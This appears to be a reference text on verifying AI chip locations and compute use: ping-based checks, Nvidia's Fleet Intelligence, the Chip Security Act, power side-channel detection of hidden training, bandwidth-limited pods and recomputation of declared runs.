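The fullest comparison of ways to locate chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judge each method by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, these criteria require that a regulator can confirm the result, that it is precise enough to be useful, that it is hard to falsify, and that the regulator can repeat the check for as long as the chip is in service. Only physical inspection and the ping method meet all four criteria.

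| Method | What the verifier relies on | Passes all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | A person who sees the chips on site | Yes |
| Ping-based verification | The timing of a signed reply | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | Chips that the owner sends to the inspector | No |
| Video inspection | Pictures that the owner transmits from the site | No |
| Inventory management tools | The owner's software and records | No |
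| Satellite positioning (GPS) | A position that the device reports | No |
| Network mapping | The networks to which the chip connects | No |

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the rejected methods fall short on security and that some also fail on verifiability or accuracy. Most are insecure because the person under suspicion handles the evidence. A chip sent by post shows that the owner can get hold of it, but not where it came from. Whoever runs the server can falsify what an inventory program reports.

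GPS is accurate to about three metres under ideal conditions, but its signal rarely gets through the walls and metal of a data centre. The civilian signal is also unencrypted, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device to imitate it for about $200. Network mapping infers a position from data such as an internet address, which an operator can disguise with widely available tools.

Video is the hardest method to judge, since it lets an inspector in Washington direct a walk through a building in Johor without travelling. Avellar and Grunewald include it among their near-term methods, but they warn that an operator can stage the scene or use AI to synthesise the feed. Image generators have become so good that a convincing picture of a server rack is no longer much evidence that the rack exists. Avellar and Grunewald would use video as a cheaper follow-up to a suspicious reading, whereas CSET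 does not consider it sufficient on its own. These positions are compatible, because a video call can help an inspector decide whether to travel but should not be enough to close a serious case.

An inspector on site can read serial numbers, count chips that are switched off or disconnected, and ask why a rack is empty, none of which a ping can do. Inspection also gives an exact location, whereas CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, too rough to tell neighbouring data centres apart. But an inspection only shows which chips were there during the visit. The operator can move them out the next day or, with enough warning, borrow chips for the day of the inspection. Visits have to be unannounced, or nearly so, and the operator's government has to let the inspectors in.

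Pings cost little to repeat, and in CSET's cost simulation inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. Avellar and Grunewald propose much the same arrangement.

Suppose an inspector visits a new data centre in Singapore, confirms that 1,000 chips are there and records that they normally answer the local server in 2 milliseconds. The server then checks them every day, and one day 300 of them take 9 milliseconds. That delay still places them within 900 km of the server, so they have not gone to China. The operator may have moved them to Malaysia, which could require a licence or at least a report, or the network company may have rerouted its traffic. IAPS mentions both a move and a change in connections as possible causes of such a jump. Software can flag the change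 within minutes and check whether other customers on the same line have slowed down, but if the cause is still unclear, someone has to call the operator and perhaps visit the site.

Someone also has to know where each chip is supposed to be, which is difficult because a chip may pass from the designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. CSET wants one body to track the intended location through every sale, whether that is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the chip designer or a trusted third party. It recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies could at first choose their own method, as long as it meets the four criteria, and BIS would decide after a trial period whether to prescribe one.

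BIS already carries out end-use checks abroad, but it has a small budget and old technology. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters or accredited private auditors could do more of the inspections. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest deployment so far came from Nvidia, the main seller of the chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips as their main business) outside the United States to use the tool. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the tool is free, and Nvidia committed in the same announcement to applying the new American remote-access rules worldwide.

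Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that customers can use Nvidia's tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, although Epoch's total includes other makers' chips and those in the United States. Nvidia will also keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery.

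Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or a list of the chip models it covers, and has not said what happens to a provider that refuses. It is also unclear whether BIS will see the data outside an audit.

It is also uncertain how the tool establishes a location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server telemetry and communication delays. Voltgrid News, drawing on Tech Times, says that it relies on attestation and that Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. An attestation is good evidence of which chip is replying, but it is evidence of where the chip is only if an independent server also times the reply, and Nvidia has not published enough to show who does the timing. If the support is as limited as Tech Times reports, the tool could not check the older H100s and H200s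 in the same way.

The requirement will probably be most useful with cloud firms that want to keep buying from Nvidia and need evidence to show an auditor. It is less useful for tracking chips that disappear between a distributor and a reseller, before any cloud provider has installed the software.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill with sponsors from both parties, would make location checks a legal duty rather than a condition set by suppliers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

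The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 leaves the choice of mechanism open. According to the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has illegally gone to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic on-site audits count. According to MIT Technology Review's reporting, relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the toughest option is a ping, which would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online.

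Rehman, writing as a non-lawyer, objects to the word "periodic" because operators who can predict when auditors will come can prepare. Nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for this reason. The objection is sound, and Commerce could address it in its regulations by requiring random or short-notice visits.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and related chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 8 December the House's defence bill included the act and two other export-control bills. They were not yet law, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Congress was on track to pass the new controls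 within days.

### The dispute over tracking

Nvidia long maintained that there was little to track. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, he said he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune, reports both statements. The debate has since shifted from whether smuggling happens to whether location checks would work and how they would affect the product.

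The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff never put anything in writing, but that when technical safeguards came up their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Two weeks later the company announced its own requirement, which makes it hard to argue that the basic function is infeasible. "Untested" is still fair with regard to smugglers, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may not work against people trying to defeat it.

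Nvidia also objected on security grounds. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company argued its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. Nvidia also had foreign customers to consider. A week earlier, Beijing had summoned its representatives to discuss American location-tracking efforts and alleged security risks in its H20 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Other opponents have compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read messages.

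The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, replies that the Clipper Chip held keys for decrypting people's communications, and that a location check has no such function. This is true of the ping itself, in which the chip signs a random number and reveals nothing about the customer's data. The worry about kill switches is stronger, because a regulator could later build one on top of location verification. IAPS itself describes "region locking", in which a chip stops or slows down when nobody can verify its location. The House committee's provision requires a way to verify location but not a way to disable the chip, and legislators could address the worry by ruling out kill switches in the text.

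Critics also fear government surveillance. The Center for AI Safety answers that companies would hold the location data, with no live feed to any agency, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSET's recommendations complicate this reply, because a central body that knows the intended location of every chip would be better at catching resold chips than dozens of companies with separate records, but would also hold the kind of database critics fear. A third party outside government could run it, though this would somewhat reduce trust on both sides.

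Supporters of the bill make somewhat stronger claims for location checks than CSET does. The Center for AI Safety calls them "proven technology" that companies can deploy at scale. CSET concludes that the checks are affordable, though their cost is not trivial, and that they would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention in the debate. These findings are a good reason to require the checks, but they give little support for relying on them to decide guilt.

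### Users, uses and silent chips

A chip can stay where its licence says and still serve a forbidden customer. Someone in Shanghai can rent a GPU in Singapore and send it work over the network, and the chip will still answer the landmark server in 2 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat location, user and use as separate things to verify. Identifying the renter requires customer records and ownership checks. The ping also cannot distinguish a drug-discovery project from the training of a frontier model, since the reply is the same whatever the chip is working on.

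The method also works only when the chip is running and connected. It is of little use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many of them change hands. Broken chips and spares may also be offline. Some lawful data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, and supporters of the Chip Security Act say these could be audited on site.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, and on an ordinary day 200 of them are silent, meaning they don't respond to the verifier. If the operator sells 50 to a smuggler, the number rises to 250, which might look like ordinary variation. The verifier can require every silent chip to respond within 30 days or be available for inspection. An inspector then finds 200 chips on the shelves and 50 missing. The last signed replies show only that the missing chips were near Singapore a month ago, and they could be anywhere by now. To find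 them, investigators need shipping papers, resellers and informants.

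## Detecting training from outside the chip

The current a chip draws depends on the work it is doing, and a sensor clipped to a power cable can record that current without reading any code or data. If an operator has declared that a site only runs finished models, these recordings could help a verifier check whether any of the chips there are also training models.

### Why training and inference draw power differently

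A training step has three phases. The chip runs the model forward on a batch of data, works backward to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the forward phase. During the update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update distinguishes training more clearly than any other feature of a single chip's trace.

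Large training runs also draw power in a regular cycle, because thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of the batch, then they all exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how the parameters should change, and wait for the slowest to finish. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power falling by roughly 30% while the chips communicate.

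Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software changes the batch at every step. It also needs much less traffic between groups of chips, and network taps could record this traffic directly. A group serving customers receives prompts and returns text, while a group helping to train a model has to share gradients for every parameter.

### Why the sensor should be outside the chip

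Chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory activity. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Collecting the readings doesn't slow the chip, and they contain no model weights or training data.

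However, the readings reach the verifier through software. A cloud provider controls that software, so it could use the readings to check its customers. An operator that owns its machines could fake the readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's result holds against such an operator only if the hardware adds signed transmission, a secure start-up for the monitoring program, and counters that software cannot alter.

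The verifier owns the external sensor that makes the record, so to disguise training the operator has to alter the computation itself, which usually makes it less efficient. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, external measurement should resist some kinds of manipulation better than attestations produced inside an adversary's data centre. FAR.AI adds that the sensors' coarseness can be an advantage where operators fear leaking commercial secrets. A person still has to fit the sensor to the right cable and seal it.

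### Learning only what is permitted

Most detection software learns from labelled examples of training, so the verifier has to anticipate how an operator might disguise it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried recording what the permitted work looks like and flagging everything else.

Kimpson clipped a coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways, such as mixing it with permitted work or altering its timing. A program cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of each, describing the signal's shape but not its size. Kimpson then used only recordings of permitted work to fit a model that scores how unusual a window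 is, and set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work exceeded.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, however the training was disguised. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor over a separate day of recordings, raising an alarm whenever it flagged three of five successive windows. That day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

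The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle. But the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. No alarms occurred while it was generating text, but the recording was so short that the true rate during generation could still be as high as six an hour. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the method catches training than that it rarely raises false alarms for busy, lawful operators. Even a low rate would produce many false alarms across a large fleet. Kimpson also trained a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not tuned to defeat this particular monitor.

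An alarm means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that performed the calculations for training but discarded every update, so no model improved. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation.

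### Vouching for the reference recording

The monitor depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work used to fit the model and set the threshold. Kimpson deliberately spoiled the reference in several ways and found two kinds of failure.

An incomplete reference causes obvious false alarms. If inspectors record text generation but forget to record the chip at rest, the monitor raises an alarm when the chip idles. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the declared idle time. That makes the monitor useless, but the verifier will notice within minutes and can record the reference again.

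An operator could make later training harder to detect by training while the inspectors make the reference recordings. The threshold depends on the most unusual windows in those recordings, so anything strange in them raises it. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, 90 seconds in all, to 340 windows of permitted work. Training then made up 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, and detection of the best-hidden training fell to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have thought the site was compliant.

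The same thing can happen by accident. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to fit the model but included it in those used to set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. A verifier could discover this fault by running known training as a test, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it. The same test would not have exposed the 90 seconds of corruption, because the monitor in that case still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The test therefore has to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about.

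Somebody therefore has to vouch that the chip did only permitted work while the reference was made. This would probably require on-site inspectors with control over the software. One visit isn't enough, because a reference made from a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the text generation on other days. The inspectors would also have to return whenever the operator introduces a new kind of work, since the reference must include all the work the operator declares. Kimpson did not test how quickly this burden grows for a company serving dozens of models. Nuclear warhead inspectors have a similar difficulty, because they must establish that a template is genuine before they compare a weapon with it.

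A verifier could avoid these visits by training a classifier on its own chips, but classifiers do not always transfer well. Kimpson ran the new recordings through two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One missed the best-hidden training entirely. The other caught it, but also classified all the permitted prompt-reading as training.

### From one GPU to a data centre

No test in the table used measurements from a real rack or cluster.

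| Test | Source of the data | Largest set-up | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson | Coil on a supply cable | One GPU | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | At least 99.9% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Coil on a supply cable | One GPU | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Eight GPUs in one machine | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
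| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power meter | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of five-minute windows flagged | 87% of day-long runs detected |

Gargiulo and Kulp tested an external sensor on 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, the widest range of models tested this way, and on 25 non-AI workloads. The four methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect was updating only a small part of the model, which leaves a shorter trace. Kimpson's near-perfect score is not directly comparable because it came from recordings that did not include this disguise.

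Rahman and Tajdari found that training was harder to hide on several GPUs than on one. They detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on machines with up to eight GPUs, where traffic between the chips provided an additional signal. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, though it uses thousands, far more than were tested here.

The evidence for a whole building comes from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues modelled a meter on the data centre's power supply and a program that tracks the training rhythm as the rhythm speeds up and slows down. The meter can be simple, but it needs to take two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would blend the high and low phases and erase the rhythm.

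At the simulation's 1% false-alarm rate, a meter that checks 288 five-minute windows a day would raise about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows, which cut false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run. However, 13% of the best-disguised runs still escaped detection for a full day. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model to the same standard. If the same were true at frontier scale, evasion would be possible but very expensive.

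In principle, training is easier to detect when more chips take part. When N chips train in step, their combined power swings grow in proportion to N, while the fluctuations of N chips doing unrelated work grow only with the square root of N. With 10,000 chips, the training rhythm should therefore be 100 times stronger relative to that background than with one chip. But large batches of lawful inference can also produce a rhythm, and so can a chip's power-management system. Some operators may also install batteries to protect the grid from power swings, and these could hide the rhythm from a meter on the incoming supply. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

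### Why power is a poor measure of quantity

Since every operation uses energy, a verifier might hope to work out from the electricity consumed how much compute an operator has hidden. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that this gives only a loose limit, because the energy cost of an operation varies:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE] ÷ r_hidden

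D is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could have used. ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything other than computing, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. On Nvidia A100s, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and a hidden one could use as little as 0.51. An operator whose declared work uses little energy per operation can therefore run hidden work as well and still keep total energy use within a plausible range.

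In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity, measured in the number format of the declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This limit is theoretical, but the researchers hid 41% in an actual trial. They could reduce the limit to 5.9% by adding several conditions, including that the verifier reruns the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, but no deployable method yet exists for confirming that speed. Power sensors are therefore more useful for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing than for measuring the amount.

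### Links too slow to share training updates

A verifier could require chips to be arranged in a way that makes large training runs impractical, instead of watching for training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a pod would have fast connections to each other, but each pod's link to the outside would be just fast enough for prompts and answers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more flexible version, with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them.

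Scher and Thiergart base their calculation on Llama 3.1 405B. In ordinary training, each pod has to send and receive a gradient for every parameter at every step. At two bytes per gradient and 6.2 seconds per step, this comes to:

405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second in each direction

For inference, they estimate that a pod can read about 40,000 tokens per second. With 17 bits to identify each token, the link has to carry:

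40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 KB per second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times more bandwidth than inference, and a limit anywhere between the two would seem to work.

Low-communication training narrows this gap. In methods such as DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. Scher and Thiergart assume that groups could communicate 100 times less often and compress each message a hundredfold. That would reduce the required bandwidth to about 13 MB per second, roughly 150 times what inference needs. They suggest a limit of 125 KB per second (1 megabit per second), which would make even this kind of training about 100 times too slow.

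Their assumptions have held up fairly well. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this type, achieved 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality. The run used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that these methods become more effective as models grow, and simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary training.

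These advances weaken the pod approach but haven't defeated it. Another 150-fold reduction in communication would eliminate the remaining margin, although the verifier could respond by requiring operators to compress their text and then lowering the limit. Very slow links are still a serious obstacle to training. In Rahman's simulations, cutting the connection between sites from 100 to 10 megabits per second made the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run about 90 times more expensive, and the proposed pod limit is ten times slower still. These figures are only a rough guide because they extrapolate from much smaller experiments and assume smaller groups of chips.

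Rahman nonetheless considers bandwidth caps one of the least viable defences, because a developer with secret sites could buy faster internet connections. That objection is convincing for undeclared compute but weaker for pods in a declared data centre, where inspectors can examine the equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists audits, surveillance cameras and cable inspections among the checks that interconnect limits might need, and expresses doubt about the limits' long-term value as distributed training improves.

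The pods would also be inconvenient for lawful operators. Loading the Llama model over a 1-megabit link would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Someone would have to supervise those transfers, because training updates could also pass through. Models that produce images or video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. The system is still a proposal, which Scher and Thiergart estimated would take less than two years to develop.

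A change in training methods could cause more trouble than faster communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that slow links would do little to stop a developer that spends most of its training compute on generating synthetic data. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning raise the same problem. A pod could send them out as ordinary text, and a power monitor that allows text generation would probably allow them too. A much smaller group of chips elsewhere could then update the model. Slow links would still limit how often the pods could receive the updated model.

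### What the signals leave out

Even reliably detecting training doesn't reveal which model the operator is training, what data it is using or how dangerous the result might be. A model for translating languages and one for planning cyberattacks can produce the same rhythm. Detection is therefore most useful where all training is forbidden, such as at a site reserved for inference or during an agreed pause. It is much less useful for enforcing the EU and California thresholds, because those laws allow training.

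Faster sensors might reveal more, but operators would have good reason to refuse them. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical emissions, and other work that reconstructed users' text. A slow meter on the building's power supply is less intrusive because it records less detail. If the operator is allowed to train, the verifier will have to ask it to declare the model, data and compute used, and find a way to check that declaration without seeing the operator's secrets.

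## Checking a declared run by recomputation and cryptographic proof

A training run is a long chain of calculations, each starting from the result of the one before. If the operator saves some of the intermediate results, a verifier can redo the calculations between two of them with the same data and code, and check whether the results match. Most proposals for checking a declared run use some form of this method, called recomputation. A newer alternative, cryptographic proof, lets the operator prove that it did a calculation without revealing the model.

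### Weight snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early scheme for governments that want to check training runs at home or in other countries. It has three parts:

- At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the model weights, or parameters, in its memory. The operator stores the copy. The inspector later needs only a hash of it, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
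- The operator keeps a training transcript for every model, containing the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions. For each hash, it has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so an inspector can ask to see any chip on the list.

Snapshots must occur at random times because the operator could otherwise load a permitted model just before each one. Signed reports sent over the network might deter most operators, but a determined one could tamper with the chips. Shavit therefore wanted inspectors to examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location. They would check each serial number, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

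The sample can be fairly small. A snapshot is evidence only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the limit. Suppose a run passes a limit of 10^25 FLOP and performs another 10^25 within the next 30 days. If the operator has 100,000 H100s, the illegal part of the run needs at least 3.9% of them. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one during those 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.7% chance of holding evidence, and inspecting 62 chips gives a 90% chance of finding some.

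Shavit estimated that catching a run of this size anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip checks a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 checks each. This assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million chips, which would require about 470 inspectors under the same method if they were as fast as Shavit assumed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

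Nobody has built the whole system, and Shavit presented it as a list of problems to solve. One problem is that AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and the firmware cannot easily detect whether the memory holds a neural network. Some chips would have to be exempt until it could. Many chips already sold also lack the necessary security features.

### The trouble with approximate matches

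The transcript check builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer records which data went into each update and saves the model at intervals. The verifier repeats selected updates and measures how far its own result is from the saved one. It has to accept small differences, because the same updates, run correctly twice, can give slightly different results.

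According to *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing outsourced training, many of these checks reduce a whole interval to one number, the distance between two end points, and a dishonest operator can exploit a generous allowance. Honest runs drift further apart over 1,000 updates than over ten, so the verifier has to widen the allowance for longer intervals, which gives the operator more room to skip work or nudge the model in an undeclared direction. *OVIG* instead compares the gradients and sets its allowance from the drift seen when different kinds of hardware repeat the same work.

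Requiring an exact match would remove the margin, but *OVIG* describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems tuned for speed. Shavit had already ruled out repeating a whole run because it would take as much compute as the original and require the operator to reveal its data and model.

### Rerunning a random sample

Checking a sample solves the cost problem, provided the operator can't know in advance which parts the verifier will choose. The procedure has four steps:

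1. The operator divides the run into segments and gives the verifier hashes of the data, the code and the model at the start and end of each one. It keeps the originals, but can no longer alter them unnoticed.
2. Once it has all the hashes, the verifier draws segments at random.
3. Trusted chips load the recorded starting point of each chosen segment and repeat the calculation.
4. A program compares the result with the recorded end point and flags any difference larger than the tolerance.

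*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers who pay a company to fine-tune or run a model. The customer reruns blocks of the work inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor sealed off from the rest of the machine. The customer then compares hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the records, and compares numbers to confirm that the calculation was right. The company computes the hashes itself, but it has to commit to them before it learns which blocks the customer will check. If it invented a block's result, rerunning the block from its starting point won't reproduce that result.

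If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier reruns k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 1% of segments false and 300 rerun, this gives

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The total number of segments does not appear in the formula, so 300 reruns work as well for a million segments as for ten thousand. Large violations are easier to catch than small ones. The 10,000-chip run from the start of this reference used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An operator that hid a separate job of 10^24 FLOP among its segments would have to falsify about 3% of them, and 100 reruns would expose it 96% of the time. If only 0.1% of segments are false, 300 reruns catch the operator just 26% of the time, and a 95% chance of detection requires about 3,000 reruns.

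The formula holds only if a false segment always fails the comparison. If the tolerance is so loose that half of false segments pass, 300 reruns detect a 1% violation 78% of the time instead of 95%. A tight tolerance can cause false alarms. If a correctly declared segment has a 0.1% chance of failing, 300 reruns will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time.

For training, shorter segments make the rerun much faster but require far more storage. If the operator of the 90-day run saves the model every hour, the run has 2,160 segments. Rerunning 300 of them repeats 14% of the run and would occupy a second cluster of 10,000 chips for twelve and a half days. If the operator saves the model every minute, rerunning 300 segments takes five hours on the same cluster. A common training set-up needs about 14 bytes per parameter to resume from a saved point, or 5.7 terabytes for a model the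 size of Llama 3.1 405B. Hourly copies would take up about 12 petabytes (12,000 terabytes), and copies every minute about 735 petabytes. A verifier that is only looking for large violations can keep the hourly copies and rerun fewer segments.

### Why honest results differ, and how much to allow

The differences come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A chip adds up millions of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which, with random choice switched off, a Qwen model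 gave 80 different answers to the same prompt across 1,000 runs.

Their own method makes these differences small enough to measure. To choose the next token, a model gives every candidate a score, the software adds random noise, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same noise. They should then choose the same token unless rounding tips a close contest, and in the experiments they agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Where they disagree, the method measures by how much:

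d = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_p + T × g_p)

Here, s is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. v marks the token the verifier would have chosen, and p marks the one the provider reported. A near-tie gives a value close to zero, while a different model gives larger values.

To set the tolerance, the verifier runs the declared model on trusted hardware, in every configuration it accepts, and records the usual range of d. It then flags a provider whose average d over many tokens falls outside that range. Within 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly separated the declared model from a cheaper copy stored in 4-bit numbers. Checking a reply is also often three to five times faster than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished text all at once.

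Accepting more kinds of hardware makes the test less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two types of GPU for one Qwen model, the range of results from honest runs grew so wide that a small change in sampling temperature became hard to detect. That change is harmless in itself, but an operator could use the same tolerance to leak secret data, encoding a bit by choosing between two nearly tied tokens. A statistical test can only limit how much data leaks this way.

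Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the verifier can often require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance for small differences. Cankaya found that widely used inference software gives bit-for-bit identical results if five things stay the same: the chip model, the software versions, the number format, the way the work is split between chips, and the batch size, which is the number of requests handled together. Two different chips of the same model gave the same answer. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so it is the only extra number the operator has to log each time the AI model runs.

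With this information, recomputation gives a pass or fail result, and the verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every rounding decision of four types of Nvidia GPU, and checked it on a complete pass through a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The program did not reproduce some compressed-model routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so an operator under inspection would have to avoid those routines.

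This is strong evidence that rounding need not be accepted as an explanation for a mismatch in inference, but Cankaya did not test training. Training also requires thousands of chips to combine their gradients, and the doubts raised in *OVIG* about exact replay still apply to it. Special software can make results independent of batch size. Cankaya cites an early version that reduced throughput by about 20%, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from its own version.

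An unexplained mismatch may come from a bug rather than cheating. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that sometimes made its models answer English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters and went unnoticed for weeks. Recomputation might have flagged that service, and someone would then have had to find the cause.

### Network taps as a record of what ran

Recomputation tests the records an operator hands over, but an operator could run a job and keep no record of it. A network tap gives the verifier separate evidence, using a splitter in the fibre-optic cable to copy the light passing in and out of a group of chips. A simple device then turns the copied traffic into hashes. The operator keeps the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes.

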